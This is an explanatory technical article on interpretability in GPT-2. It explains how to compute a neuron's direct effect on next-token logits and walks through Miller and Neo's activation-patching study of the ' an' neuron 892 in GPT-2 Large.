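# Finding GPT-2 neurons that directly raise the score of the correct next token

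## How a GPT-2 neuron reaches the next-token scores

GPT-2 is a language model that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. OpenAI released it in four sizes, in stages beginning in February 2019. It is a transformer, the design behind most large language models since, and consists of a stack of layers that turn vectors (lists of numbers) into other vectors, using weights set in training. Half of those layers contain thousands of units called neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things and are hard to describe, but some have a simple effect. When one of these becomes active, it adds a fixed vector to the model's running state, and that vector raises the score of a particular next token, such as " an", without relying on any later layer. Researchers can calculate this effect, search a whole model for neurons that have it,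 and test the neurons they find by switching them off.

### Tokens and scores

GPT-2 splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced the model, describes the method, byte pair encoding, which starts from the 256 possible bytes and merges frequent sequences into longer units. Without restrictions, this method created separate tokens for variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so Radford, Wu and colleagues stopped it from merging letters with punctuation. They still let it merge spaces with letters, so the space before a word usually belongs to the word's token. For example, Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation lists "Hello" as token 15496 and " Hello", with a space in front, as token 18435. Anyone who claims to have found a neuron for "an" therefore has to specify which token they mean, since the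 version with the space is normally the article and the version without it is often a fragment of a longer word.

Each token has its own row in the embedding matrix. A row holds 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 1,600 in the largest. The model looks up the row for each token and adds a second vector that depends on the token's position. It then carries one vector per position and uses the final vector at each position to predict the next token. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore yields 1,000 predictions, and the text contains the correct next token for all but the last. The correct token may not be the one GPT-2 ranks first.

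At the end of the model, GPT-2 uses the final vector at each position to compute a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A token's logit is the dot product of the final vector with that token's vector in the unembedding matrix. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding (the two are "tied"), so the vector that represents " an" in the input is also used to compute the logit for " an".

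Softmax then turns logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total over the vocabulary:

probability of token *t* = exp(logit of *t*) / sum of exp(logit) over all 50,257 tokens

Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 1 to every logit leaves them unchanged. Adding 1 to just one token's logit multiplies that token's odds by about 2.7, which would raise its probability from 10% to roughly 23%. A neuron that raises the correct token's logit therefore helps the prediction only if it doesn't raise the competing tokens' logits just as much.

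### Layers that add

Between the embedding and the unembedding, GPT-2 has a stack of blocks with the same structure, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward (MLP) layer. In an attention layer, each attention head takes information from the vectors at the current and earlier positions and puts the result at the current position. A feed-forward layer works on each position separately.

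Neither kind of layer replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an output and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named the running vector the residual stream and described it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. At the end of the stack, then:

final residual stream = embedding + all attention outputs + all feed-forward outputs

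Researchers say that a layer "reads" from the stream and "writes" to it, where writing means adding to what is already there. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless another layer adds something that cancels it.

Each layer works on a normalised copy of the stream. LayerNorm produces this copy by subtracting the mean of the vector's entries, dividing by their standard deviation, then multiplying each entry by a learned gain and adding a learned bias. Radford and colleagues placed a LayerNorm at the input of each layer and another after the last layer, just before the unembedding. Early transformers normalised at the output of each block, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. In such a model, later normalisations would repeatedly rescale an early contribution. In GPT-2, the sum stays intact until the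 final LayerNorm, whose divisor depends on the whole vector.

The four sizes differ in depth and width:

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Width of the residual stream | Neurons per layer | Neurons in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 36 | 1,280 | 5,120 | 184,320 |
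| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 million | 48 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 307,200 |

Here, "layers" means the number of blocks, and each block's feed-forward layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Layers and neurons are numbered from zero, so the last layer of GPT-2 Small is layer 11, and the last neuron in that layer is 3,071. Radford and colleagues printed lower parameter counts, from 117 million to 1,542 million, which OpenAI later corrected.

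All four models are tiny by 2026 standards, which is part of their appeal. Their weights are open, and searching every neuron in GPT-2 Small takes little compute. Researchers have also retrained GPT-2 from scratch several times, which they rarely do with newer and larger models because it costs too much. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) studied five copies of the Small architecture and five of the Medium, each trained from a different random starting point. Comparing such copies helps show whether a neuron is an accident of one training run. By the paper's measure most are, since only 1 to 5% of neurons had counterparts in the other copies that consistently activated on the same inputs.

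### The feed-forward layer as a sum over neurons

A neuron in GPT-2 has two sets of weights, each as long as the residual stream is wide. At a given position it takes the dot product of its input weights with the normalised stream, adds a bias, and passes the result through a fixed curve called GELU. The outcome is a single number, the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies its output weights by that number. Writing *a* for an activation and **w** for a vector of output weights, the output of one layer of GPT-2 Small at one position is

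*a*₀**w**₀ + *a*₁**w**₁ + … + *a*₃₀₇₁**w**₃₀₇₁ + **b**

where **b** is a bias vector that belongs to the layer as a whole. The more common way to write this uses two large matrices. The sum is the same computation, regrouped so that each neuron has a term of its own.

GELU (Gaussian error linear unit) multiplies its input *x* by Φ(*x*), the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below *x*. Large positive inputs pass through almost unchanged (3 becomes just under 3), an input of 1 gives about 0.84, and large negative inputs give practically zero. In between, the output dips to a minimum of about −0.17. An "inactive" neuron may therefore still subtract a small multiple of its output weights, but never a large one. For example, a neuron that raises the logit of " an" when active can lower it only slightly in other contexts.

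The text affects only the multiplier on a neuron's output weights. The weights themselves are fixed after training, so they point in the same direction whatever text GPT-2 is processing. Gurnee and colleagues make the same distinction between the input weights, which determine which inputs activate a neuron, and the output weights, which determine its effects downstream. So a search for token-promoting neurons can begin by examining the weights, without running the model.

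Neurons in the same layer do not take input from each other, because all 3,072 read the same normalised vector, which the model computes before any of them adds its output. The first components that a neuron in layer 5 can affect are the attention heads of layer 6.

Individual neurons are also better to study than the 768 individual entries of the residual stream because they are more likely to be meaningful, though this isn't guaranteed. One could rotate the stream and adjust every matrix that touches it without changing the model's behaviour, so there is no special reason to expect a single entry to mean anything. Ferrando and colleagues explain that neurons can't be rotated in this way, because GELU acts on each one separately.

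### Direct, indirect and total effect

The final residual stream is a sum that includes every feed-forward output, and each feed-forward output is itself a sum over neurons. Every neuron's vector, even in layer 0, is therefore a separate term in the input to the final LayerNorm, whose output is used directly in the dot products that give the logits. This route exists before training, but whether a neuron contributes anything useful through it depends on training.

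In GPT-2 Small, six attention layers and six feed-forward layers follow the feed-forward layer of layer 5. The influence of a neuron in that layer can pass through or bypass each of these twelve, which gives 4,096 possible paths to the next-token scores, and only the direct path bypasses all twelve.

In an example with invented numbers, the text is "She poured him a cup of", the correct next token is " tea", and a neuron in layer 5 is active at " of". Setting the neuron's activation to zero and recomputing everything after it lowers the logit of " tea" by 0.9, so the neuron's total effect on that logit is +0.9. Removing the neuron's vector from only the final sum, while keeping the output of every later layer as it was in the original run, lowers the logit by 0.4, so the direct effect is +0.4.

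The remaining +0.5 is the indirect effect, which passes through later layers. For example, a neuron in layer 8 might have input weights that match the vector from layer 5 and output weights that also favour " tea". The two parts add up to the total only if the divisor in the final LayerNorm stays constant.

An indirect effect can also be negative. If the neuron caused later layers to lower the score of " tea" by 0.4, this would cancel its direct effect, leaving a total effect of zero. Conversely, a neuron may barely change the logits directly but still matter a great deal because a later layer uses the vector it writes. Neurons in the last feed-forward layer have no indirect effect because there are no later layers.

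The direct route also stays at one position. If the neuron had been active earlier, at " poured", its vector would have entered the stream there and directly affected only the prediction of the token right after " poured". It could have influenced the prediction of " tea" only indirectly, if a later attention head carried its contribution forward.

### Where the idea comes from

The practice of multiplying vectors inside GPT-2 by the unembedding matrix goes back to *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by nostalgebraist. The post introduced the logit lens, which treats the residual stream after an intermediate layer as if it were the final one and shows which tokens score highest. In GPT-2 XL the results often made sense well before the last layer. Given the fragment "an aut" from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, intermediate layers ranked "oreceptor" first, and later layers ranked the correct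 "oregressive" first. After "model with 175", intermediate layers ranked " million" first, and GPT-2's final prediction was a comma, although the correct token was " billion".

nostalgebraist offered an explanation. Each layer adds to its input, so a layer that does little leaves the stream nearly as it was, and the usual penalty on large weights encourages training to spread a computation over many small steps. Both tendencies keep the layers working in a shared set of directions. Nothing forces this, however. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer, compute exactly the same outputs, and defeat the lens entirely. The post also included a case in which the lens shows little until late: when a passage repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" rises to the top only in the last few layers, even though the model must have kept a usable record of the first.

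The logit lens applies to the whole residual stream at once. Elhage and colleagues showed how to separate the stream into parts by expanding a transformer's computation into a sum over end-to-end paths. One of these, the "direct path", runs from the token embedding to the unembedding without passing through any layer. They also multiplied the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one to measure how much the later layer uses the earlier one's output. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding weights in the same way gives the neuron's connection to each token. They did not do this for neurons in that paper, which concentrated on models with at most two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. They called their lack of progress on feed-forward layers a major weakness.

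A product of this kind is easy to over-read because it always yields a number. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 neurons writing into the same 768 dimensions as its 50,257 token vectors, so nearly every neuron will have some nonzero connection to nearly every token, if only by accident. The shared set of directions also holds less well in some models and layers than in others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two other open language models, and that even where it seemed to work, intermediate layers could represent the same features differently from the final one. The direct route exists in those models too, but if a middle layer writes a vector for later layers to convert, multiplying it by the unembedding before that conversion may score tokens more or less at random. The same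 caution applies to a neuron in the middle of GPT-2.

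## Computing one neuron's direct effect

After GPT-2 has run on a text, one line of arithmetic gives a neuron's direct effect on the logit of a token *t* at a given position:

direct logit effect = *a* × (**w** · **v**ₜ) / σ

Here *a* is the neuron's activation and **w** is its vector of output weights. **v**ₜ is the token's unembedding vector after two small adjustments, and σ is the LayerNorm scale, the number the final LayerNorm divides the stream by at that position. Researchers call this procedure direct logit attribution. It also works for an attention head or a whole layer if that component's output replaces *a***w**.

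### Where the formula comes from

A token's logit is the dot product of its unembedding vector **u**ₜ with the output of the final LayerNorm. With **r** for the final residual stream, **g** for LayerNorm's learned gain and **β** for its learned bias,

logit of *t* = **u**ₜ · (**g** ⊙ (**r** − mean of **r**) / σ + **β**)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The scale σ is the standard deviation of the entries of **r**, with a tiny constant added under the square root so that the model never divides by zero.

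Two rearrangements simplify this without changing the result. LayerNorm multiplies each entry of the stream by a gain, and the dot product then multiplies it by an entry of **u**ₜ. Both numbers are fixed after training, so one can multiply them together in advance, which researchers call folding the gain into the unembedding. The other rearrangement subtracts the mean from the token's vector instead of from the stream. For example, take a stream of (1, 2, 6) and a token vector of (3, 0, 0). Centring the stream gives (−2, −1, 3), and the dot product is −6. Centring the token vector instead gives (2, −1, −1), and the dot product is again −6. So **v**ₜ is the unembedding vector multiplied by the gain, minus the mean of its own entries, and

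logit of *t* = (**r** · **v**ₜ) / σ + **β** · **u**ₜ

The last term is the same in every text, but it can still matter. In GPT-2 Small, it favours " John" over " Mary" by about 1 logit, according to *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial from TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying models like GPT-2.

Since **r** is the sum of everything the model has added to the stream, its dot product with **v**ₜ is a sum of separate dot products. A neuron's term in **r** is *a***w**, so its share of the logit is *a* × (**w** · **v**ₜ) / σ. The dot product **w** · **v**ₜ is the neuron's congruence with the token and can also serve as a search score. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) used the same property to split each feed-forward layer's output into smaller updates, projected each onto the vocabulary, and often found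 recognisable concepts among the tokens.

### A worked example

In this invented example, the text is "The cat climbed the" and the correct next token is " tree". At the last position, a neuron's activation is 3 and the LayerNorm scale is 12. The dot product of the neuron's output weights with the adjusted vector for " tree" is 8, so the neuron's direct effect on " tree" is 3 × 8 / 12 = +2 logits.

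The neuron also affects every other token's logit. If its dot product with " fence" is 2, it raises that logit by 3 × 2 / 12 = 0.5. It therefore raises the logit of " tree" by 1.5 relative to " fence", which multiplies the odds of " tree" against " fence" by *e*^1.5, or about 4.5.

The scale matters as much as the other two numbers. With the same activation and weights, a scale of 24 would halve both effects. A neuron can therefore have different direct effects in two texts even if it is equally active in both.

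### What the formula holds fixed

The formula exactly divides up a logit that GPT-2 has already computed, but it only approximates how the logit would change without the neuron. Removing *a***w** from the stream would change σ, the standard deviation of the stream's entries, even if every later layer kept its original output. The formula keeps σ at the value measured with the neuron present.

*Further comments*, a technical note by the TransformerLens developers, suggests that researchers can mostly treat the scale as a constant because it applies to the whole stream at once, though this is less safe for a component that makes up a good fraction of the stream's length. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured the error for attention heads in GPT-2 Small. The researchers subtracted each head's output from the final stream, recomputed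 LayerNorm, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the direct logit attribution figure. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the two differed by an average of 49% of the typical effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. In a version of GPT-2 Small fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, the difference was zero.

They did not measure this error for neurons. A single neuron usually adds less to the residual stream than an attention head does, but that doesn't guarantee a smaller percentage error, because for small vectors the effect and the error shrink together.

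Comparing two tokens removes much of the problem. In the cat example, suppose that everything except the neuron gives " tree" 14 logits and " fence" 13.5, and that removing the neuron lowers the scale from 12 to 11.9. Dividing by the smaller scale raises those figures to 14.12 and 13.61. Removing the neuron then lowers the logit of " tree" by 1.88 instead of 2 and that of " fence" by 0.39 instead of 0.5, but the gap between them still shrinks by almost exactly 1.5. The error largely cancels because 14 and 13.5 are close. For neurons that act mainly by changing the scale, the formula still gives almost no effect, whichever tokens are compared.

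### Gains that make no difference

Adding the same amount to every token's logit doesn't change the softmax output, so an increase in the correct token's logit means little unless it is compared with the changes in other tokens' logits. Researchers make this comparison in three ways.

**Subtracting the mean.** One can subtract the neuron's average effect over the whole vocabulary from its effect on the correct token. This is equivalent to subtracting the average of all the unembedding vectors from each one before the calculation. It is a separate step from the centring in the derivation, which used the mean of the 768 entries of one vector. This method doesn't require choosing a rival token, and the contributions of different neurons still add up. But the average counts implausible tokens as much as plausible ones. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in GPT-2 Medium that boosts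 tokens beginning with a space and suppresses those that don't. When the next token should start a new word, such a neuron would score well for almost any correct token, although it does little to favour one word over another.

The calculation can replace **v**ₜ with the correct token's vector minus a rival token's vector, so that anything a neuron adds equally to both scores cancels. The TransformerLens tutorial does this for sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", where " Mary" is correct and " John" is the rival. Over eight such prompts, GPT-2 Small scored the correct name an average of 3.5 logits above the rival, which corresponds to being about 33 times as probable. Each name in a pair is correct in one prompt and the rival in another, so a constant bias towards " John" also cancels in the average.

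The result depends on which rival token is chosen. On a similar prompt in the tutorial, GPT-2 Small gave " Mary" a probability of 70%, " the" 4.7% and " John" 4.5%. A neuron that raises the scores of names relative to articles would have a positive effect when " Mary" is compared with " the", but might have none when the rival is " John". Ordinary text rarely has an obvious rival. The highest-ranked wrong token is a reasonable choice, though it changes from one position to the next.

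**Using log probability.** The log probability of the correct token takes every competitor into account, in proportion to its probability, and training optimises this quantity directly. If a neuron changes the logit of each token *j* by Δⱼ, and *p*ⱼ is that token's probability without the neuron, then

gain in log probability of *t* = Δₜ − log(sum of *p*ⱼ × exp(Δⱼ) over all tokens)

Suppose that " tree" and " fence" each have a probability of 20% without the neuron, and that the neuron adds 2 to the logit of " tree", adds 0.5 to the logit of " fence", and leaves all other logits unchanged. This raises the probability of " tree" to 61%, a gain of 1.12 in log probability. With the scale held fixed, a second neuron with identical effects on the logits would raise the probability to 91%, but the gain in log probability would be only 0.39, about a third as much. If " tree" had already been at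 90%, no neuron could have raised its log probability by more than 0.11.

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, used log probability to score neurons in two larger models, GPT-J and Qwen3-8B. They added a neuron's vector to the residual stream at that layer, converted the result to probabilities without running the later layers, and measured the rise for the target token. They treated these scores as approximately additive. Setting the most important 1% of neurons to zero cut accuracy on related factual questions by more than 90%, while zeroing a random 1% cut it by less than 10%. This is evidence that their method found neurons that matter, but it doesn't isolate the neurons' direct effect, because zeroing a neuron also changes the input to later layers.

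Ranking thousands of neurons at one position is easier with the correct token's mean-subtracted logit or its logit difference from a rival token, because neither measure depends on the order in which one counts the neurons. Log probability is better for judging how much a neuron or group of neurons improved the prediction. For small effects, the change in log probability is approximately the neuron's effect on the correct token's logit minus its average effect on all tokens' logits, weighted by each token's probability. This approximation can be summed across neurons.

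### Baselines and signs

The formula compares a neuron's activation with zero. We can instead compare it with the neuron's average activation *ā* over a sample of text by replacing *a* with *a* − *ā*. If a neuron is nearly always inactive, its average is close to zero, so both versions give nearly the same result. But if the neuron in the cat example had an average activation of 2.5, its effect on " tree" would fall from +2 logits to (3 − 2.5) × 8 / 12, or about +0.33, because its average activation accounts for the other 1.67.

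Gurnee and colleagues found that some GPT-2 neurons are active on most tokens, mainly in the first quarter of the layers. With a zero baseline, the measured effect of these neurons includes a constant push that works much like a bias. With a mean baseline, it includes only the effect of how their activation in this text differs from their average. But the average depends on the sample, so a neuron may have one baseline on news articles and another on computer code. Any later test should use the same baseline as the calculation, so if the test sets the neuron to zero, the calculation should compare with zero.

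With a zero baseline, the sign of the effect depends on the signs of the activation and the dot product. GELU can return slightly negative numbers, so all four combinations occur. The figures below are invented and use a scale of 12:

| Activation | Dot product with the token | Effect on the token's logit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | +2 |
| 3 | −8 | −2 |
| −0.17 | 8 | −0.11 |
| −0.17 | −8 | +0.11 |

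In the last row, the neuron is essentially off and its output weights oppose the token, yet it makes a small positive contribution because its activation is slightly negative. GELU's minimum is about −0.17, so a single neuron contributes little this way. But thousands of neurons may be slightly negative at once, so counting every neuron with a positive effect would include many that don't promote the token in the usual sense. Requiring a positive activation as well as a positive effect excludes them.

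A mean baseline produces larger effects of this kind. For example, a neuron that usually suppresses " tree" might have an average activation of 2 and a dot product of −8. If its activation is 0 here, the zero baseline gives it no effect, while the mean baseline gives it (0 − 2) × (−8) / 12 = +1.33 logits. The neuron's inactivity leaves the score of " tree" higher than it would be in a typical text, but the neuron wrote nothing that raises the score.

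### All neurons at one position

The following pseudocode computes every neuron's mean-subtracted direct effect on the correct next token at position *p*, using GPT-2's original weights and a zero baseline. `U` has one row per token, and `W_out[L]` has one row per neuron in layer `L`.

```
run GPT-2 on the text and store the activations

r     = final residual stream at p, before the last LayerNorm
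sigma = sqrt(mean((r - mean(r))^2) + epsilon)

v = gain * (U[correct] - average of all rows of U)
v = v - mean(v)

for each layer L:
    effect[L] = activation[L, p] * (W_out[L] @ v) / sigma
```

The `@` takes the dot product of **v** with every neuron's output weights at once, giving 36,864 numbers for GPT-2 Small, one per neuron. Replacing the average row with `U[rival]` gives the effect relative to a rival token, and omitting the average row gives the raw logit effect.

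The pseudocode saves memory by storing only one number per neuron. Computing each neuron's full vector *a***w** first would mean storing 768 numbers per neuron, or about 113 megabytes per position at standard precision and 116 gigabytes for a text of 1,024 tokens. *transformer_lens.ActivationCache*, the TransformerLens reference page for stored activations, also warns that stacking the vectors of all neurons is practical only for small models or short inputs.

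A simple check can catch many mistakes. The contributions of all components, plus the biases, must add up to the logit that GPT-2 computed:

logit of *t* = token and position embeddings + attention heads + neurons + layer biases + **β** · **u**ₜ

Every term except the last is a dot product with **v**ₜ divided by σ. In GPT-2 Small, the sum covers two embedding vectors, 144 heads, 36,864 neurons and the biases of 24 layers. The two sides should agree to within rounding error. If they differ by an amount that depends on the token but not on the text, the likely cause is a missing **β** · **u**ₜ. If the difference varies with position, the code may have used the scale from the wrong position. With mean-subtracted effects, the total should match the logit minus the average logit, and the last term needs the same subtraction. With a mean baseline, the sum must also include the part that comes from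 the neurons' average activations.

This check would not detect swapped labels between two neurons, because the total would stay the same. It is therefore worth testing a few neurons individually by subtracting *a***w** from **r**, keeping σ fixed, and confirming that the logit falls by the predicted amount. Neither check shows how the model would behave without the neuron, because both leave the later layers' outputs unchanged.

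### How TransformerLens prepares the weights

TransformerLens can fold and centre the weights in advance. Its developers describe the steps in *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*:

- It folds each LayerNorm's gain and bias into the weights that follow. For the final LayerNorm, the bias becomes a fixed addition to each token's logit.
- It centres the weights that write to the residual stream, including each neuron's output weights. This leaves the predictions unchanged because every LayerNorm removes the mean anyway.
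- It subtracts the average token vector from the unembedding, which shifts all the logits at a position equally.
- It moves the constant part of each attention head's output into a single bias for the layer. This changes how the sum splits between heads and biases, but not what any neuron contributes.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, so the final LayerNorm gain has to be folded into a separate copy. Folding it into the shared matrix would also change the input token embeddings.

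Older code got prepared weights automatically. In version 3 of TransformerLens, the recommended way of loading a model keeps the original weights, and users who want the prepared ones must call `enable_compatibility_mode()`. The developers explain in *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* that analyses written for prepared weights give wrong attributions on the original ones. They also warn against calling the function twice, because this repeats the centring. Recovering the original weights requires reloading the model.

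The pseudocode above assumes the opposite and applies the gain itself, so running it on prepared weights with the original gain would count the gain twice. The prepared model's logits also differ from the original's by a shared shift, so anyone checking that the two models match should compare log probabilities.

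## Patching neurons one at a time: the " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large

In English, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the sound that follows. GPT-2 outputs one token at a time, so it has to produce the article before the word that determines it. In 2023, Joseph Miller and Clement Neo investigated how it does this and found a single neuron in GPT-2 Large, neuron 892 in layer 31, that strongly influences whether the model predicts " an". The work began as a 48-hour hackathon entry, *We Discovered An Neuron*. They later examined the neuron's output weights, tested it on about 10 million tokens of text, and began searching for similar neurons.

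### The apple and the lemon

Miller and Neo had trouble finding any prompt that made " an" the top prediction. They gave up on GPT-2 Small and moved to GPT-2 Large, which gave " an" a probability of 64% after the prompt "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear ...". Without the first sentence, the model favoured other continuations, such as "picked up".

For comparison, they replaced "apple" with "lemon" in the prompt, which made " a" more likely than " an". Both prompts call for an indefinite article, so comparing them isolates the choice between " a" and " an". The comparison can't detect a neuron that raises the scores of both articles equally in both prompts, though such a neuron may account for much of the 64%.

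Miller and Neo first applied the logit lens to the apple prompt and subtracted the logit of " a" from the logit of " an" at each stage of the model. The difference tended to favour " a" in earlier layers, then jumped towards " an" after the feed-forward part of layer 31. One reader estimated the jump from their plot at about 1.5 logits. Miller and Neo think the earlier layers favour " a" because they mostly establish that an indefinite article comes next, and " a" is more common.

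The jump shows that layer 31 added something that favours " an" over " a". But the logit lens covers only one run at a time, so it can't show whether the layer would have added the same thing after "lemon".

### From layers to single neurons

Activation patching compares the two prompts directly. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model. With the fruit prompts, these are:

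1. Run GPT-2 on the apple prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the lemon prompt and record the logits.
3. Run it on the lemon prompt again, but replace one activation with the stored value from the apple run, then let the model compute everything after it as usual.

Miller and Neo scored each patch by how far it moved the model from its lemon answer towards its apple answer:

recovery = (*D* patched − *D* lemon) / (*D* apple − *D* lemon)

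*D* is the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a". A recovery of 0 means the patch left *D* unchanged, and 1 means it raised *D* to its value on the apple prompt. A negative recovery means the patch shifted *D* further towards " a". As an invented example, suppose *D* is +1 on the apple prompt and −3 on the lemon prompt. A patch that raises *D* from −3 to −1 has a recovery of 2/4, or 50%, even though " a" still has the higher logit.

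The percentage depends on the comparison prompt as well as on the model. Miller and Neo swapped a word for a similar one, which is the method Zhang and Nanda recommend. The main alternative, adding random noise to the word's embedding, may put the model into states that ordinary text never produces. When Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 XL on factual questions, the peak effects of feed-forward layers were two to five times as large with noise as with word swaps.

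Miller and Neo first patched whole layers. Attention layer 26 appeared to bring information about " apple" to the position of " picked", which has to happen before the model can favour " an" there. Among the feed-forward layers, layers 0 and 31 stood out. Zhang and Nanda note that layer 0's feed-forward output has a large influence in GPT-2 whatever the task, so that result was no surprise. Nanda has guessed that this layer acts as an extension of the token embedding. If so, patching it is close to putting "apple" back into the prompt.

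Patching the feed-forward output of layer 31 recovered 49% of the logit difference. Miller and Neo then patched the layer's 5,120 neurons one at a time, which leaves the other neurons in the layer unchanged. Patching neuron 892 alone recovered 50%.

Patching this one neuron therefore worked slightly better than patching the whole layer that contains it. Miller and Neo concluded that the rest of the layer was entirely unhelpful. This is right about the other 5,119 neurons combined, but some of them could favour " an" while others cancel their effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that components with negative effects can make part of a mechanism appear to recover as much as the whole, or more. The recoveries of individual neurons also need not add up to the layer's, because later layers respond nonlinearly to their inputs.

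The 49% also seems low compared with the logit lens result, in which layer 31 appeared to account for the entire shift to " an". Miller and Neo weren't sure why. They suggested that layer 33's feed-forward layer might add to the logit of " a" on the lemon prompt, and that patching layer 31 might do little to stop this.

To illustrate with the invented numbers above, suppose *D* is −1 just before layer 31's feed-forward layer on both prompts. After "apple", the feed-forward layer adds 2 and later layers add nothing, so *D* ends at +1. After "lemon", it adds nothing and later layers subtract 2, so *D* ends at −3. Layer 31 accounts for the whole shift within the apple run, but for only half of the difference between the two runs. If the later layers still subtract 2 after the patch, the recovery is 50%.

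### Whether the neuron acts directly

The 50% is a total effect. After the patch, GPT-2 Large still runs layers 32 to 35, which contain four attention layers and four feed-forward layers, and the new value can affect the output of all eight.

Miller and Neo pointed out that the neuron could have produced the same result without directly raising the logit of " an". It might have lowered the logit of " a", which has the same effect on the difference between the two logits. Or its output might have pointed in an unrelated direction that caused a neuron in a later layer to raise " an". Heimersheim and Nanda add that a patch that merely damages the model can also score well. The model starts with a high probability on the wrong answer, so indiscriminate damage tends to lower that answer most. They recommend checking the two logits separately.

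The neuron's output weights are good evidence that much of the effect is direct. Their dot product with a token's vector is the neuron's congruence with that token. Miller and Neo found that neuron 892's congruence with " an" was far higher than with arbitrary tokens such as " any" and " had". Across the whole vocabulary, only a few tokens had unusually high congruence, including " an", " An", "An" and, some way below them, "an". The neuron's highest congruence was with " an", and no other neuron in GPT-2 Large had a higher congruence with that token.

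If later layers kept their lemon outputs and the LayerNorm scale stayed fixed, the patch would change the logit difference by

(*a* apple − *a* lemon) × (**w** · **v** for " an" − **w** · **v** for " a") / σ

where *a* is the neuron's activation in each run. The second bracket is positive, because " an" has the highest congruence of any token. The direct effect therefore favours " an" as long as the neuron is more active after "apple" than after "lemon". Congruence alone doesn't give its size.

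As a judge of *We Discovered An Neuron*, Nanda suggested multiplying the output weights by the unembedding matrix to find the tokens whose scores the neuron raises and lowers most. He also wanted to know how much of its effect came through later layers. Miller and Neo addressed the first point with their congruence scores, but they didn't divide the 50% into direct and indirect parts. Path patching could do that by changing the neuron's output along one chosen route.

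### What activates the neuron

Copying an activation from the apple run into the lemon run shows that the activation is enough to restore some of the behaviour, but not that the model needs it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Restoring the neuron's activation is enough to bring back the answer, even though the circuit also needs the head, because the activation already reflects the head's output. Similarly, neuron 892's activation in the apple run reflects whatever layers 0 to 30 computed about the fruit.

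The opposite test would remove the neuron's contribution from the apple run. Miller and Neo tried a version of this during the hackathon by reversing the sign of the neuron's activation. In his feedback, Nanda objected that ablation means setting an activation to zero. He added that GELU never gives strongly negative values, so reversing the sign was more likely to break something else. He preferred replacing the activation with its average or with a value from another text. The evidence that GPT-2 Large needs neuron 892 is therefore weaker than the evidence that the neuron can shift the choice.

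Miller and Neo also looked briefly at what activates the neuron. They measured how closely the residual stream matched the neuron's input weights across layers. The match began to build around layer 16, and no single layer before the neuron was mainly responsible. The input weights have a fairly high dot product with " an", so the neuron tends to activate when the stream already contains some of the " an" direction, and then it adds more. They suggested that neuron 892 works at least partly as a signal booster, which would mean it strengthens a choice of article that starts in earlier layers.

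Research on newer models gives a better idea of where the choice between "a" and "an" might start. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models at the position where they predict the article. They trained a linear map to predict the word after the article from the model's state at that position. In examples where the model predicted both the article and the word correctly, the map's top five predictions in late layers included the correct word about 90% of the time. They also found a direction in the token embeddings that separates words by their first sound rather than their spelling, so "hour" counts as starting with a vowel sound and "university" doesn't. Shifting the model's state along the matching direction switched the article in up to 84–90% of cases, depending on the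 model.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should continue with "an accountant". The two smallest Qwen-3 models they tested always chose "a", and only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, gave "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. They broke the feed-forward computation down into learned features, which are meant to be easier to interpret than neurons. Features for "accountant" activated other features that raised the score of "an". When they changed the "accountant" features but froze all the others, so that only direct effects remained, the probability of the correct article changed much less than it did without the freezing.

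Neuron 892 resembles the features that raise the score of "an" rather than those that represent the coming word. Neither study included GPT-2, but if earlier layers had already predicted " apple", that would explain why the neuron is active at " picked" and would fit the result for attention layer 26.

### The neuron in ordinary text

Neuroscope, a website Nanda built, shows the 20 texts that most strongly activate a given GPT-2 neuron. For neuron 892, the token after each peak activation was " an". But the 20 strongest examples reveal little about a neuron's usual behaviour, so Miller and Neo ran GPT-2 Large on pile-10k, a varied sample of about 10 million tokens, split into prompts of 1,024 tokens.

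At every position they recorded the neuron's activation and whether " an" was the model's top prediction. They grouped the activations into bins 0.2 wide and calculated the share of positions in each bin where " an" was the top prediction. This share rose somewhat noisily with activation, and was nearly always 100% in bins above about 10.

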